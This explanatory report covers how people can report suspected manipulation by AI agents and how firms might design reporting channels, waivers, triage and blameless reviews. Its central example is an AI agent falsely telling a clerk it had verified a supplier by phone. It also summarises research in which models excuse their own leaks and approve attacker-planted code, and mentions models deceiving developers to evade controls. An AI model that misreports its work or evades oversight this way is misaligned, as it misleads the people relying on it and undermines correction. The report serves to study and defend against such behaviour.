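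Where they do apply, the duty to report falls on the firm, which still has to hear about the incident from its own staff. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, so an employer may not punish them for the report. But that protection generally leaves other conduct, such as skipping a phone call, to ordinary law, and the Act doesn't require the firm to forgive an operator who comes forward.

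The Act's duty to keep logs, though less prominent, may help more. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An operator who knows the evidence will last that long has less reason to stay silent and wait for it to disappear, as air traffic controllers once did with their tapes, which were kept for 30 days. The operator can also use the log to show that the agent made a false claim.

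### California's duties cover catastrophes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Members of the public can report them there too. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

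The definition is narrow. It covers, for example, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, so a model that deceives a customer's accounts clerk isn't covered.

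SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel. According to AIWI, the law requires monthly updates for the person who reported, quarterly summaries for the company's officers and directors, and a yearly notice telling employees their rights. OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to any of these three, although the company may do them anyway.

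The law could protect a developer's employee who reports a dangerous model, even if the employee has also made a mistake with it. Here too, it would protect only the disclosure. It doesn't cover the clerk, because the clerk works for a customer of the developer.

Some evidence from another field suggests that compulsory reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where these laws applied. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that required companies to report these cases too. Companies may likewise use a narrow definition of an AI incident to avoid reporting.

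Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required service providers to give users channels for reporting problems.

### One form for many developers

Outside China, anyone who wants to report suspicious AI behaviour to a developer first has to find the right form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know these systems existed or which one to use, so people outside the field, such as accounts clerks, are unlikely to know either.

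Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's security programme, the CERT Coordination Center (an American organisation that handles software vulnerabilities) and the AI Incident Database. The forms had between 4 and about 20 compulsory fields, and the longest had 53 fields in total. Longer forms give the recipient more information but discourage people from reporting.

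Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the reporter to volunteer other details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also needed to know the model's version, the product it ran in and how the reporter had accessed it. A clerk who uses a model through the firm's payment software may not know any of this. The firm's IT department could fill in the form more easily, but the clerk would have to tell them about the problem first.

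FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt to replace these forms with one. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the FLARE-AI form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and the person can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report without giving their identity, or choose developers, security agencies and databases to receive it. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports.

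The clerk could easily report this way, describing the false assurance without discussing the missed phone call, and nobody at the firm would need to know. This is close to the low-effort channel that, under the cost model, best suits people with weak suspicions. But neither the bank nor the firm would learn about the payment, so the money would stay lost and the agent would keep running.

FLARE-AI is unfinished. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that when the system launched on 1 July 2026, the demonstration version could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Anyone who wanted to reach other organisations had to send the report themselves. FLARE-AI also doesn't format reports for regulators, so a company can't rely on it to meet its legal duties.

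FLARE-AI also offers no legal protection. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves difficult questions about the liability of people who report. The log that proves the agent's false claim may contain a supplier's bank details. Sending it to an outside organisation could breach the employer's confidentiality rules, and the clerk would then have that breach to admit as well as the original mistake.

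It is not yet known whether the form gets more people to report. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use early versions of the form to report flaws they had already found. Those researchers had gone looking for flaws and could be proud of finding them. Someone who believed a false assurance and lost money may react to the form differently.

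People may not report a problem to the AI developer at all. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. If people treat AI the same way, their reports will often go to the company that sold the software and reach the developer of the underlying model only if that company passes them on.

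### What people post on X

Some people post publicly about suspicious AI behaviour instead of filling in a reporting form. The Loss of Control Observatory counts AI incidents that users post on the social network X, and found 306 in July 2026. With this approach, nobody has to find a form or wait for a developer to publish its data, and a single well-documented post can reveal a kind of behaviour that developers hadn't seen.

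The number doesn't measure how common these incidents are, because it leaves out people who noticed nothing, don't use X or chose not to post. It could rise because AI systems behave worse, because more people use them, or because one popular post prompts others to share similar stories. Some posts may also be exaggerated or lack context that would explain what the system did.

As a source of self-reports, public posts probably contain too many near misses that somebody caught and too few successful deceptions of people at work. People post more readily when the AI looks absurd or alarming and they look blameless. An engineer might happily share a screenshot of an agent that tried to delete a folder and failed. The clerk who lost $40,000 has little reason to tell strangers, and the firm's confidentiality rules probably forbid it.

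A post also does not protect the user. It may carry their name, and an employer can read it. Deleting it later may not help if others have copied it.

### Learning from reports and punishing people for them

Most of these channels don't protect reporters from the consequences of their own mistakes, possibly because of what organisations want from reports. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and railways. They distinguish between the goal of learning from incidents so that they don't happen again and the goal of holding somebody responsible for them.

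In principle, one system could serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two goals need different designs. If a regulator invites companies to volunteer their mistakes and then fines them, the companies will stop volunteering. Systems built for learning tend to be voluntary, accept near misses and send reports to a body that can't punish anyone, while those built for accountability tend to be compulsory, cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator that can act. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both may need separate systems.

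OpenAI's policy has some of this separation. A review of an AI safety concern is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it is not a formal investigation. But the Compliance team oversees both these reviews and reports of misconduct, and OpenAI doesn't promise to keep what it learns in a review out of a misconduct case. If the engineer's report revealed a bypassed access control, the company could open such a case.

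The reporting duties in Europe and California serve accountability more than learning, because they require companies to tell the authorities about serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, these rules will miss most of the incidents an organisation could learn from.

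Separation also has drawbacks. If nothing people report can count against anyone, a careless company could use the system to avoid accountability. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate, because nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions unless the channel allows it.

Wei and Heim think anonymity suits people outside the chain of responsibility for an incident, such as members of the public. Employees inside it can report to a learning system under their own names or confidentially, but they need extra assurances before they will take part. The clerk is inside the chain, and the published policies don't offer such assurances.

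Reporting to a neutral body has worked in American aviation, but less well on the railways. The railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim see further obstacles in AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. AI also causes harm in many different industries, so no single group of professionals would take ownership of the system as pilots do in aviation.

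### Protection for people who report others

Whistleblower law fits the clerk poorly, and even people who expose others can have less protection than they expect. AIWI warns that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major American law on financial wrongdoing, does not protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court settled that point in the Digital Realty case. AIWI adds that existing whistleblower laws may not cover some AI safety concerns at all, especially outside California.

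AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI takes this as a sign that internal reporting may be riskier, but the figure alone can't show that. If 90% of whistleblowers start by telling their employer, they would account for 90% of cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

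Reward schemes follow the same logic. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties, but not those convicted of a crime connected with the case. The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the American government, but a court can cut the share of anyone who planned and started the fraud, and anyone convicted for their part gets nothing. These rules stop people from profiting from their own crimes. They wouldn't bar a clerk who was deceived by an AI agent, but the schemes pay for evidence that somebody broke the law, and an agent may mislead a clerk without anyone breaking the law.

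Developers also set conditions on reporting. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises to promptly evaluate security vulnerabilities that outside researchers report in good faith, but requires the researchers to have obeyed all applicable laws throughout their research. This is reasonable for people who deliberately probe a company's systems, but someone who stumbled on a flaw while breaking a rule might read the condition and decide not to report it.

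The table applies the clerk's test to each channel. It shows whether the channel would accept a report that includes the reporter's own mistake, and what its operator would promise about that mistake.

| Channel | Who can use it | Would it take the report? | Promise about the reporter's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Staff and contractors | Yes | None; performance management remains possible |
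| Anthropic's thumbs-down button | Staff and users | Yes, but with little detail | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Deployers and providers | Only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, their safety staff and the public | Only for catastrophic risks and violations of the law | None; it protects certain staff from retaliation for the disclosure |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Yes | None, but the person need not give a name |
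| A post on X | Anyone | Yes | None |

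## How should an organisation design reporting of suspected AI manipulation?

An organisation should promise not to punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly, let them report with one click, and have someone ready to help within minutes. It should also prevent the suspected AI from accessing the reports. A few of these choices are based on evidence about AI and more on evidence from phishing, aviation and software engineering, but the design as a whole is untested.

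### What makes AI harder than phishing

The phishing report button is the obvious model, but AI manipulation differs from phishing in three ways that affect the design.

Organisations often can't tell whether a suspected manipulation happened. An AI's odd answer can be harder to check than a suspicious link, and it may be a lie, a fault or ordinary variation. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in August 2025, when users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the early reports looked much like the usual mix of feedback, and the company's own tests didn't detect the problem. The cause was three overlapping faults with different symptoms, one of which at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. The faults reduced the quality of answers and didn't involve manipulation, but a firm investigating a clerk's suspicion could face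 the same confusion.

Unlike a phishing email, an AI agent can also answer questions. The clerk asked the agent twice about the supplier and got the same false assurance both times. If the clerk asked whether to report the matter, the agent might explain the doubt away. It is unclear how often this would work. As a precaution, the agent should have no control over the report button, and pressing the button should stop the agent from replying or acting on that case until somebody has looked at it.

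Finally, workplace AI systems often record what people do with them. Microsoft logs the prompts and responses in its Copilot Chat assistant, and a customer's IT administrators can search those logs. A clerk who knows this may expect the firm to discover the mistake anyway.

### The promise

The clerk's firm could adopt a penalty waiver like this one:

> If you think an AI system may have misled you, tell us, even if you aren't sure. If you report within 24 hours of first suspecting it, we will not discipline you, cut your pay or mark down your performance review for an honest mistake that the report reveals. If you report later, we will still count the report in your favour. Honest mistakes include skipping a required check because an AI system said it had been done. This promise applies even if money was lost or your suspicion turns out to be wrong. It also covers using an AI tool we have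 not approved, but you must stop using the tool, and we will help you find another. It does not cover theft, deliberate harm, reports you know to be false, destroying records, or repeating a shortcut after we have warned you about it in writing. Two people outside your management line, one of whom knows your job, will decide whether an exclusion applies. They will give you reasons, and you can appeal. We cannot make promises on behalf of the police, regulators or courts.

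The second clause matters most for the clerk, because aviation's exclusions would probably leave the clerk unprotected. The third clause protects a clerk who reports a doubt and then learns that the supplier really has changed banks.

A 24-hour limit is much shorter than the limits in aviation, because a bank transfer gets harder to recover with time. But a strict deadline would give someone who missed it a reason never to report, so late reports should still earn some credit. Both the limit and the credit are guesses that a firm would have to adjust with experience.

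Extending the waiver to unapproved tools is more controversial. Managers may feel that it rewards people for ignoring the rules, and an employee who pasted customer records into a public chatbot may have caused a data breach that the firm must disclose. But the firm has the fewest records for these tools, so it may learn of a problem only if the employee reports it. The waiver therefore forgives past use of unapproved tools but does not permit further use.

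The exclusion for repeated shortcuts, together with random checks of payments, should limit any carelessness that the waiver encourages.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a system for reporting harm from AI after its release, and cites aviation's confidential reports and limited immunity as precedents. The system would use reports from developers and users to inform governments and the industry, so the proposal doesn't settle how an employer should treat its own staff. The best evidence for the waiver is still the rise in reports from Danish air traffic controllers, but Denmark changed several other things at the same time.

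### The recipient

A line manager knows the work and may sit nearby, but also decides on the clerk's pay and may have pushed to adopt the agent. An independent party, such as an outside ombudsman, has less reason to blame the clerk but can't suspend the agent or authorise a recall. A security team can do the urgent work but may be accustomed to treating staff as a source of risk.

The firm could divide the job of handling reports. A security desk with someone always on call would receive every report and deal with the money and the agent. The independent party would decide whether the waiver applies, and would accept reports from people who don't want to approach the desk. The line manager would learn only what they needed to repair the damage. American aviation's use of NASA to collect safety reports supports keeping reports away from the people who punish.

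Staff need a single place to send reports, because they can't be expected to know which team is responsible. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Of the incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9% of those raised by automatic monitors. The people reporting were engineers and customers of a cloud service, and an accounts clerk would probably find it even harder to pick the right team.

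Whoever receives the report also needs the authority to stop the agent and a way to keep work going without it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab that can pause or restrict a model and fall back on a weaker, trusted model or a human-led process. If the clerk's firm can return to manual approvals for an afternoon, the person on call has less reason to hesitate before stopping the agent.

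The report should be confidential by default rather than anonymous, since the payment record identifies the clerk anyway. An anonymous option still suits someone reporting a general pattern. ServiceNow, a business software company, offers one in its system for managing AI concerns. According to its *Report an AI case anonymously*, the reporter gets a key and a number to follow the case or add information later without giving a name.

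### The form

An ordinary report can involve a lot of work. According to ServiceNow's *Report an AI case form*, an anonymous reporter must choose one of 12 types of issue, write a summary and describe what happened. The clerk doesn't know what caused the problem, so can't tell whether to choose "AI System Malfunction", "Adversarial Attack" or "Autonomy & Human Oversight".

The anonymous form also removes most symbols, partly to protect the reporter's identity, so "$40,000" would become "40000" and a line pasted from a log might become unreadable. The form for staff who sign in has a free-text description field, where ServiceNow suggests including steps to reproduce the problem. A clerk can't easily reproduce a false assurance, and trying would mean going back to the agent.

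Microsoft's feedback button for its Copilot assistants requires much less. When someone submits thumbs-down feedback, Microsoft always receives the prompt and the response. It may also ask permission to collect the rest of the chat and log files, with a preview where possible. However, the button exists to improve the product, and an employer can turn it off. The IT administrator can also see who sent the feedback.

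The clerk's firm could combine Microsoft's automatic attachments with a way to ask for help:

| Feature | ServiceNow's anonymous form | Copilot's thumbs-down | Proposed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work required | Choose a type, write a summary and a description, pass a test for bots | Click, then submit | One click |
| Conversation | The reporter describes it | Latest prompt and response attached; the rest optional | Attached, with the agent's activity log |
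| Details of the system | The reporter describes them | Optional log files | Model, version and time filled in |
| "I acted on it" | No such box | No such box | Optional box, shown after the report has gone |
| Urgent help | The reporter can rate the case as critical | None | A "Help me undo this" button that rings the person on call |

Experience with AI gives some support for attaching conversations to reports automatically. During Anthropic's trouble in 2025, privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't sent in as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the problem. Attaching the conversation gives the desk an example without giving it access to everyone else's conversations. The attachment may include private material, so the reporter should be able to see what was sent and ask the desk to delete anything irrelevant.

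The "I acted on it" box appears after the report has been sent, so nobody has to confess to raise the alarm. In the 15-month phishing study, few of the people who reported after a mistake left a similar box empty. The firm shouldn't treat an empty box as a lie, because the log will record the approval anyway. Ticking the box would help the clerk, because the desk would immediately check for damage it could still undo.

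The remaining questions should let people say when they are unsure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a first report ask only for what the person can reasonably provide, and let them mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Details can follow in later reports under the same case number. This is an untested principle, but Longpre and colleagues found that security researchers who tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form complained about missing "unknown" options.

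People with only a faint suspicion might prefer to ask a question. ServiceNow's *AI cases and inquiries* describes a separate route for questions about AI systems. The clerk could ask, "Can this agent phone suppliers?" If the answer is no, the agent's claim to have verified the details looks much more suspicious. The firm should then turn the question into a report without making the clerk start again.

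### The response

The first reply should come from a named person who thanks the clerk and asks what needs undoing. They can then ring the bank together. This help gives people a reason to report even when they expect no reward. Small gifts had no measurable effect on phishing reports.

The reply to a report shouldn't explain the problem away before anyone has investigated it. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's executives first attributed this to changes it had already announced. Anthropic later acknowledged three missteps.

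One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that users who sent feedback or posted specific examples made the fixes possible. The company also reset usage limits for all subscribers, which partly compensated them. It is unclear whether any of this changed how willing people were to report the next problem. But an employee who reports a problem, is told that the agent is working as intended, and later turns out to have been right may not report the next one.

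Employees who make a report should also hear how the case ended. For phishing, "malicious" or "harmless" is usually enough, but reports of suspected AI manipulation need a third verdict, "unresolved". The organisation could tell the employee that it found no proof, has kept the log and will reopen the case if a colleague reports something similar. Calling such a report false would discourage the employee and might be wrong.

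### Sorting the reports

An easy form will bring in many false reports, and each one takes time to check. Whether a report is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be right and how much the firm could save. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes of staff time, which costs $20. If acting the same day saves an average of $20,000 on a misdirected payment, the check pays for itself whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 0.1%. If the report concerns a summary whose errors would cost only $100, the chance has to exceed 20%.

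The desk should therefore sort reports mainly by how much harm is possible and how soon it becomes permanent, not by how certain the reporter sounds. Low-stakes reports can wait for a weekly search for patterns, which should compare them with a dated list of changes to the agent. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change it had made to its servers that day.

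People's reports aren't necessarily less reliable than automatic alerts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 6.6% of the incidents that people raised were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors raised. But most of the incidents were slow or failing services, which are easier to recognise than manipulation.

False reports can also be deliberate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract the people who run it, and that AI agents will make convincing fakes easier to write. Requiring staff to sign in reduces this risk for the main channel, though not for an anonymous one.

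A firm that uses AI to sort the reports should not give the job to the agent that already handles its paperwork. Even if that agent has no intention of hiding anything, it may judge its own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate how correct or risky various actions were. Models were often more lenient about an action they had just taken than about the same action in a fresh conversation.

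In one coding test, a model rating code in a fresh conversation scored a working solution above a faulty one about 99% of the time. That fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, this bias towards its own work made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. In a simulation with company emails, one model sometimes scored its own leak of confidential documents 0 out of 10 for risk, after scoring the same action 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation.

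Telling a model that it had written something caused little bias by itself. The bias arose when the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. A fresh conversation therefore removes much of this bias, even with the same model, but other problems remain. The same model may have the same blind spots, an attacker's instructions may still be in the log, and an agent that can read reports could learn who has complained about it. These experiments also had models rate actions rather than sort complaints from staff.

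The safest arrangement is for a person to read every urgent report. A different model, with no access to the suspected agent's memory, could group the rest and suggest priorities, but it shouldn't be able to close a case. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises AI developers to measure what share of known bad behaviour an AI monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. An organisation could test its sorting model the same way, by mixing old reports with known outcomes into the new ones.

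Delaney and colleagues also recommend a low threshold for recording odd behaviour by a model, because the aim is to find warning signs as well as confirmed cases. Recording everything is manageable as long as the firm investigates some reports more thoroughly than others.

### A review that doesn't look for a culprit

Once the urgent work is over, the firm needs to find out why the false assurance worked. Software engineers use blameless postmortems for this, which are written reviews of what went wrong that avoid accusing anyone. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by the Google engineers who keep the company's services running, explains how Google conducts them.

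Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a review, such as lost data, a long outage or a problem monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also request one. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Senior engineers check whether the draft examines the causes thoroughly enough and the planned fixes are adequate. The team then shares the review as widely as it can.

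The clerk's firm could hold a review whenever a payment goes out after an agent's false claim, somebody has to suspend an agent, or a person notices an incident before the monitoring does. Writing in the review that "the clerk failed to phone the supplier" leads to a reprimand, while writing that "the approval screen accepted the agent's word as proof of a phone call" leads to a change in the screen, such as a field that only the phone system can fill in.

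Reviewers should assume good intentions from the people involved, but not from the agent. They have to consider that an attacker or the agent's training may have led it to mislead the clerk, so they need records that the agent didn't write. The agent shouldn't draft the review, for the same reason that it shouldn't sort the reports.

Google also rewards people for admitting mistakes. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described a software release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had reversed the change immediately, and received two small cash bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience that included the company's founders. A clerk who reported a bad payment within minutes would deserve similar credit, but the firm should ask the clerk before telling the story, because some people would find the applause humiliating.

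Google credits its reviews with reducing outages, and the later version of its *Postmortem Culture* chapter claims that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. Neither version compares teams that use the method with teams that don't. Google's engineers are also used to discussing faults in systems they built, whereas a clerk may never have seen a review end without somebody getting in trouble. The method is worth copying because it costs little and gives the firm something to fix, but its effect on reporting is unproven.

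### Could better logs replace the waiver?

A manager might object that this leniency is unnecessary because a firm that logs everything the agent and the clerk do will find the mistakes itself, and clerks who know that will confess.

The cost model gives this argument some support. Suppose the one-click form reduces the effort of reporting to 0.1, while the penalties stay at 10 for a concealed mistake and 2 for a reported one. The table shows how likely discovery must be before the clerk does better by reporting:

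| | Clerk is sure of the mistake | Clerk sees a one-in-five chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | Above 21% | Above 25% |
| Full waiver | Above 1% | Above 5% |

In the model, then, a firm that caught a third of its hidden mistakes could do without the waiver. But a firm can log a mistake without ever finding it. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, had raised 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Monitors still detected most incidents, but they tracked things like failed requests and slow responses. Users often noticed the problem when the service was running normally but giving bad answers. A false assurance to a clerk would be a problem of this kind.

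The firm may also find out too late to recover the money. A log records what the clerk approved but not why the agent's answer was convincing, which the firm needs to know to protect everyone else.

The opposite argument is that close monitoring destroys the trust that reporting depends on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* (2026) complains that an administrator who generates these logs can read users' prompts in full. The logs cover up to 30 exchanges from the previous 30 days. Someone who had asked Copilot about a medical problem or a difficult boss might be alarmed to learn this. Staff who feel watched could move to public chatbots on their own phones, where the firm can't see what they do.

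This is plausible, but these sources don't measure whether logging makes people trust their employer less or report less often. Without logs, though, the clerk couldn't prove what the agent said, and the investigation would depend on one person's memory. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping records detailed enough to trace an incident conflicts with the privacy of the people in them. They recommend consent or anonymisation, but removing names helps little in an office with two accounts clerks.

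The better compromise is to keep full logs and restrict access to them. The firm could record everything the agent does but open a conversation only when somebody reports it, a random audit of the agent selects it, or there is evidence of serious harm. The clerk could see a record of each time a conversation of theirs was opened. Managers would not be allowed to use the logs for performance reviews. If an audit found a mistake before the clerk reported it, the firm would ask the clerk about it before deciding anything, and the waiver would still apply if the clerk had not suspected the problem or had suspected it for less than 24 hours.

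With those limits, logs and the waiver support each other. Logs make it riskier to hide a mistake and protect an honest clerk from taking all the blame, while the waiver encourages people to report mistakes that nobody has found in the logs. The firm has to keep its promises about both.

### The clerk's morning, replayed

Suppose the clerk's firm had all of this in place. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried that step, or something close to it, with AI systems. "Analogous" means the evidence comes from another field, and "conjecture" means the step rests on reasoning alone.

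| Time | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The approval screen warns that the phone system shows no call to the supplier. The clerk is busy, believes the agent and dismisses the warning. | Tested: similar warnings led volunteers to follow less of a chatbot's steered advice, though many still followed it, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues found |
| 11:00 | The supplier's email arrives with the old account number. The clerk remembers the waiver and decides to report. | Analogous: aviation |
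| 11:01 | The clerk presses the report button. | Analogous: phishing |
| 11:01 | The agent can no longer reply to the clerk or act on the case. | Conjecture |
| 11:01 | The conversation and the log go to the security desk. | Conjecture, though Anthropic's difficulties in 2025 suggest that it would help |
| 11:02 | The clerk ticks "I acted on it" and asks for help. | Analogous: phishing |
| 11:05 | The person on call thanks the clerk, and together they ring the supplier and then the bank. | Analogous: recovery of fraudulent transfers |
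| 11:20 | The desk suspends the agent and returns to manual approvals. A separate model searches the logs for similar claims, and a person checks what it finds. | Tested in part: models judge actions less leniently in a fresh conversation |
| 16:00 | The clerk hears what the firm has found so far and that the waiver applies. | Analogous: aviation and phishing |
| The next week | A blameless review leads the firm to block changes of bank details until the phone system has recorded a call. | Analogous: software engineering |

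If the supplier confirms at 11:05 that it has changed banks, the call to the bank is unnecessary and the firm has spent a few minutes on a false report. The agent still claimed a check it never made, so the desk keeps the case open, and the waiver still covers the missed phone call.

If the supplier's email never arrives, the firm's best chance of catching the payment is a record of the dismissed warning, provided somebody reads it the same day.
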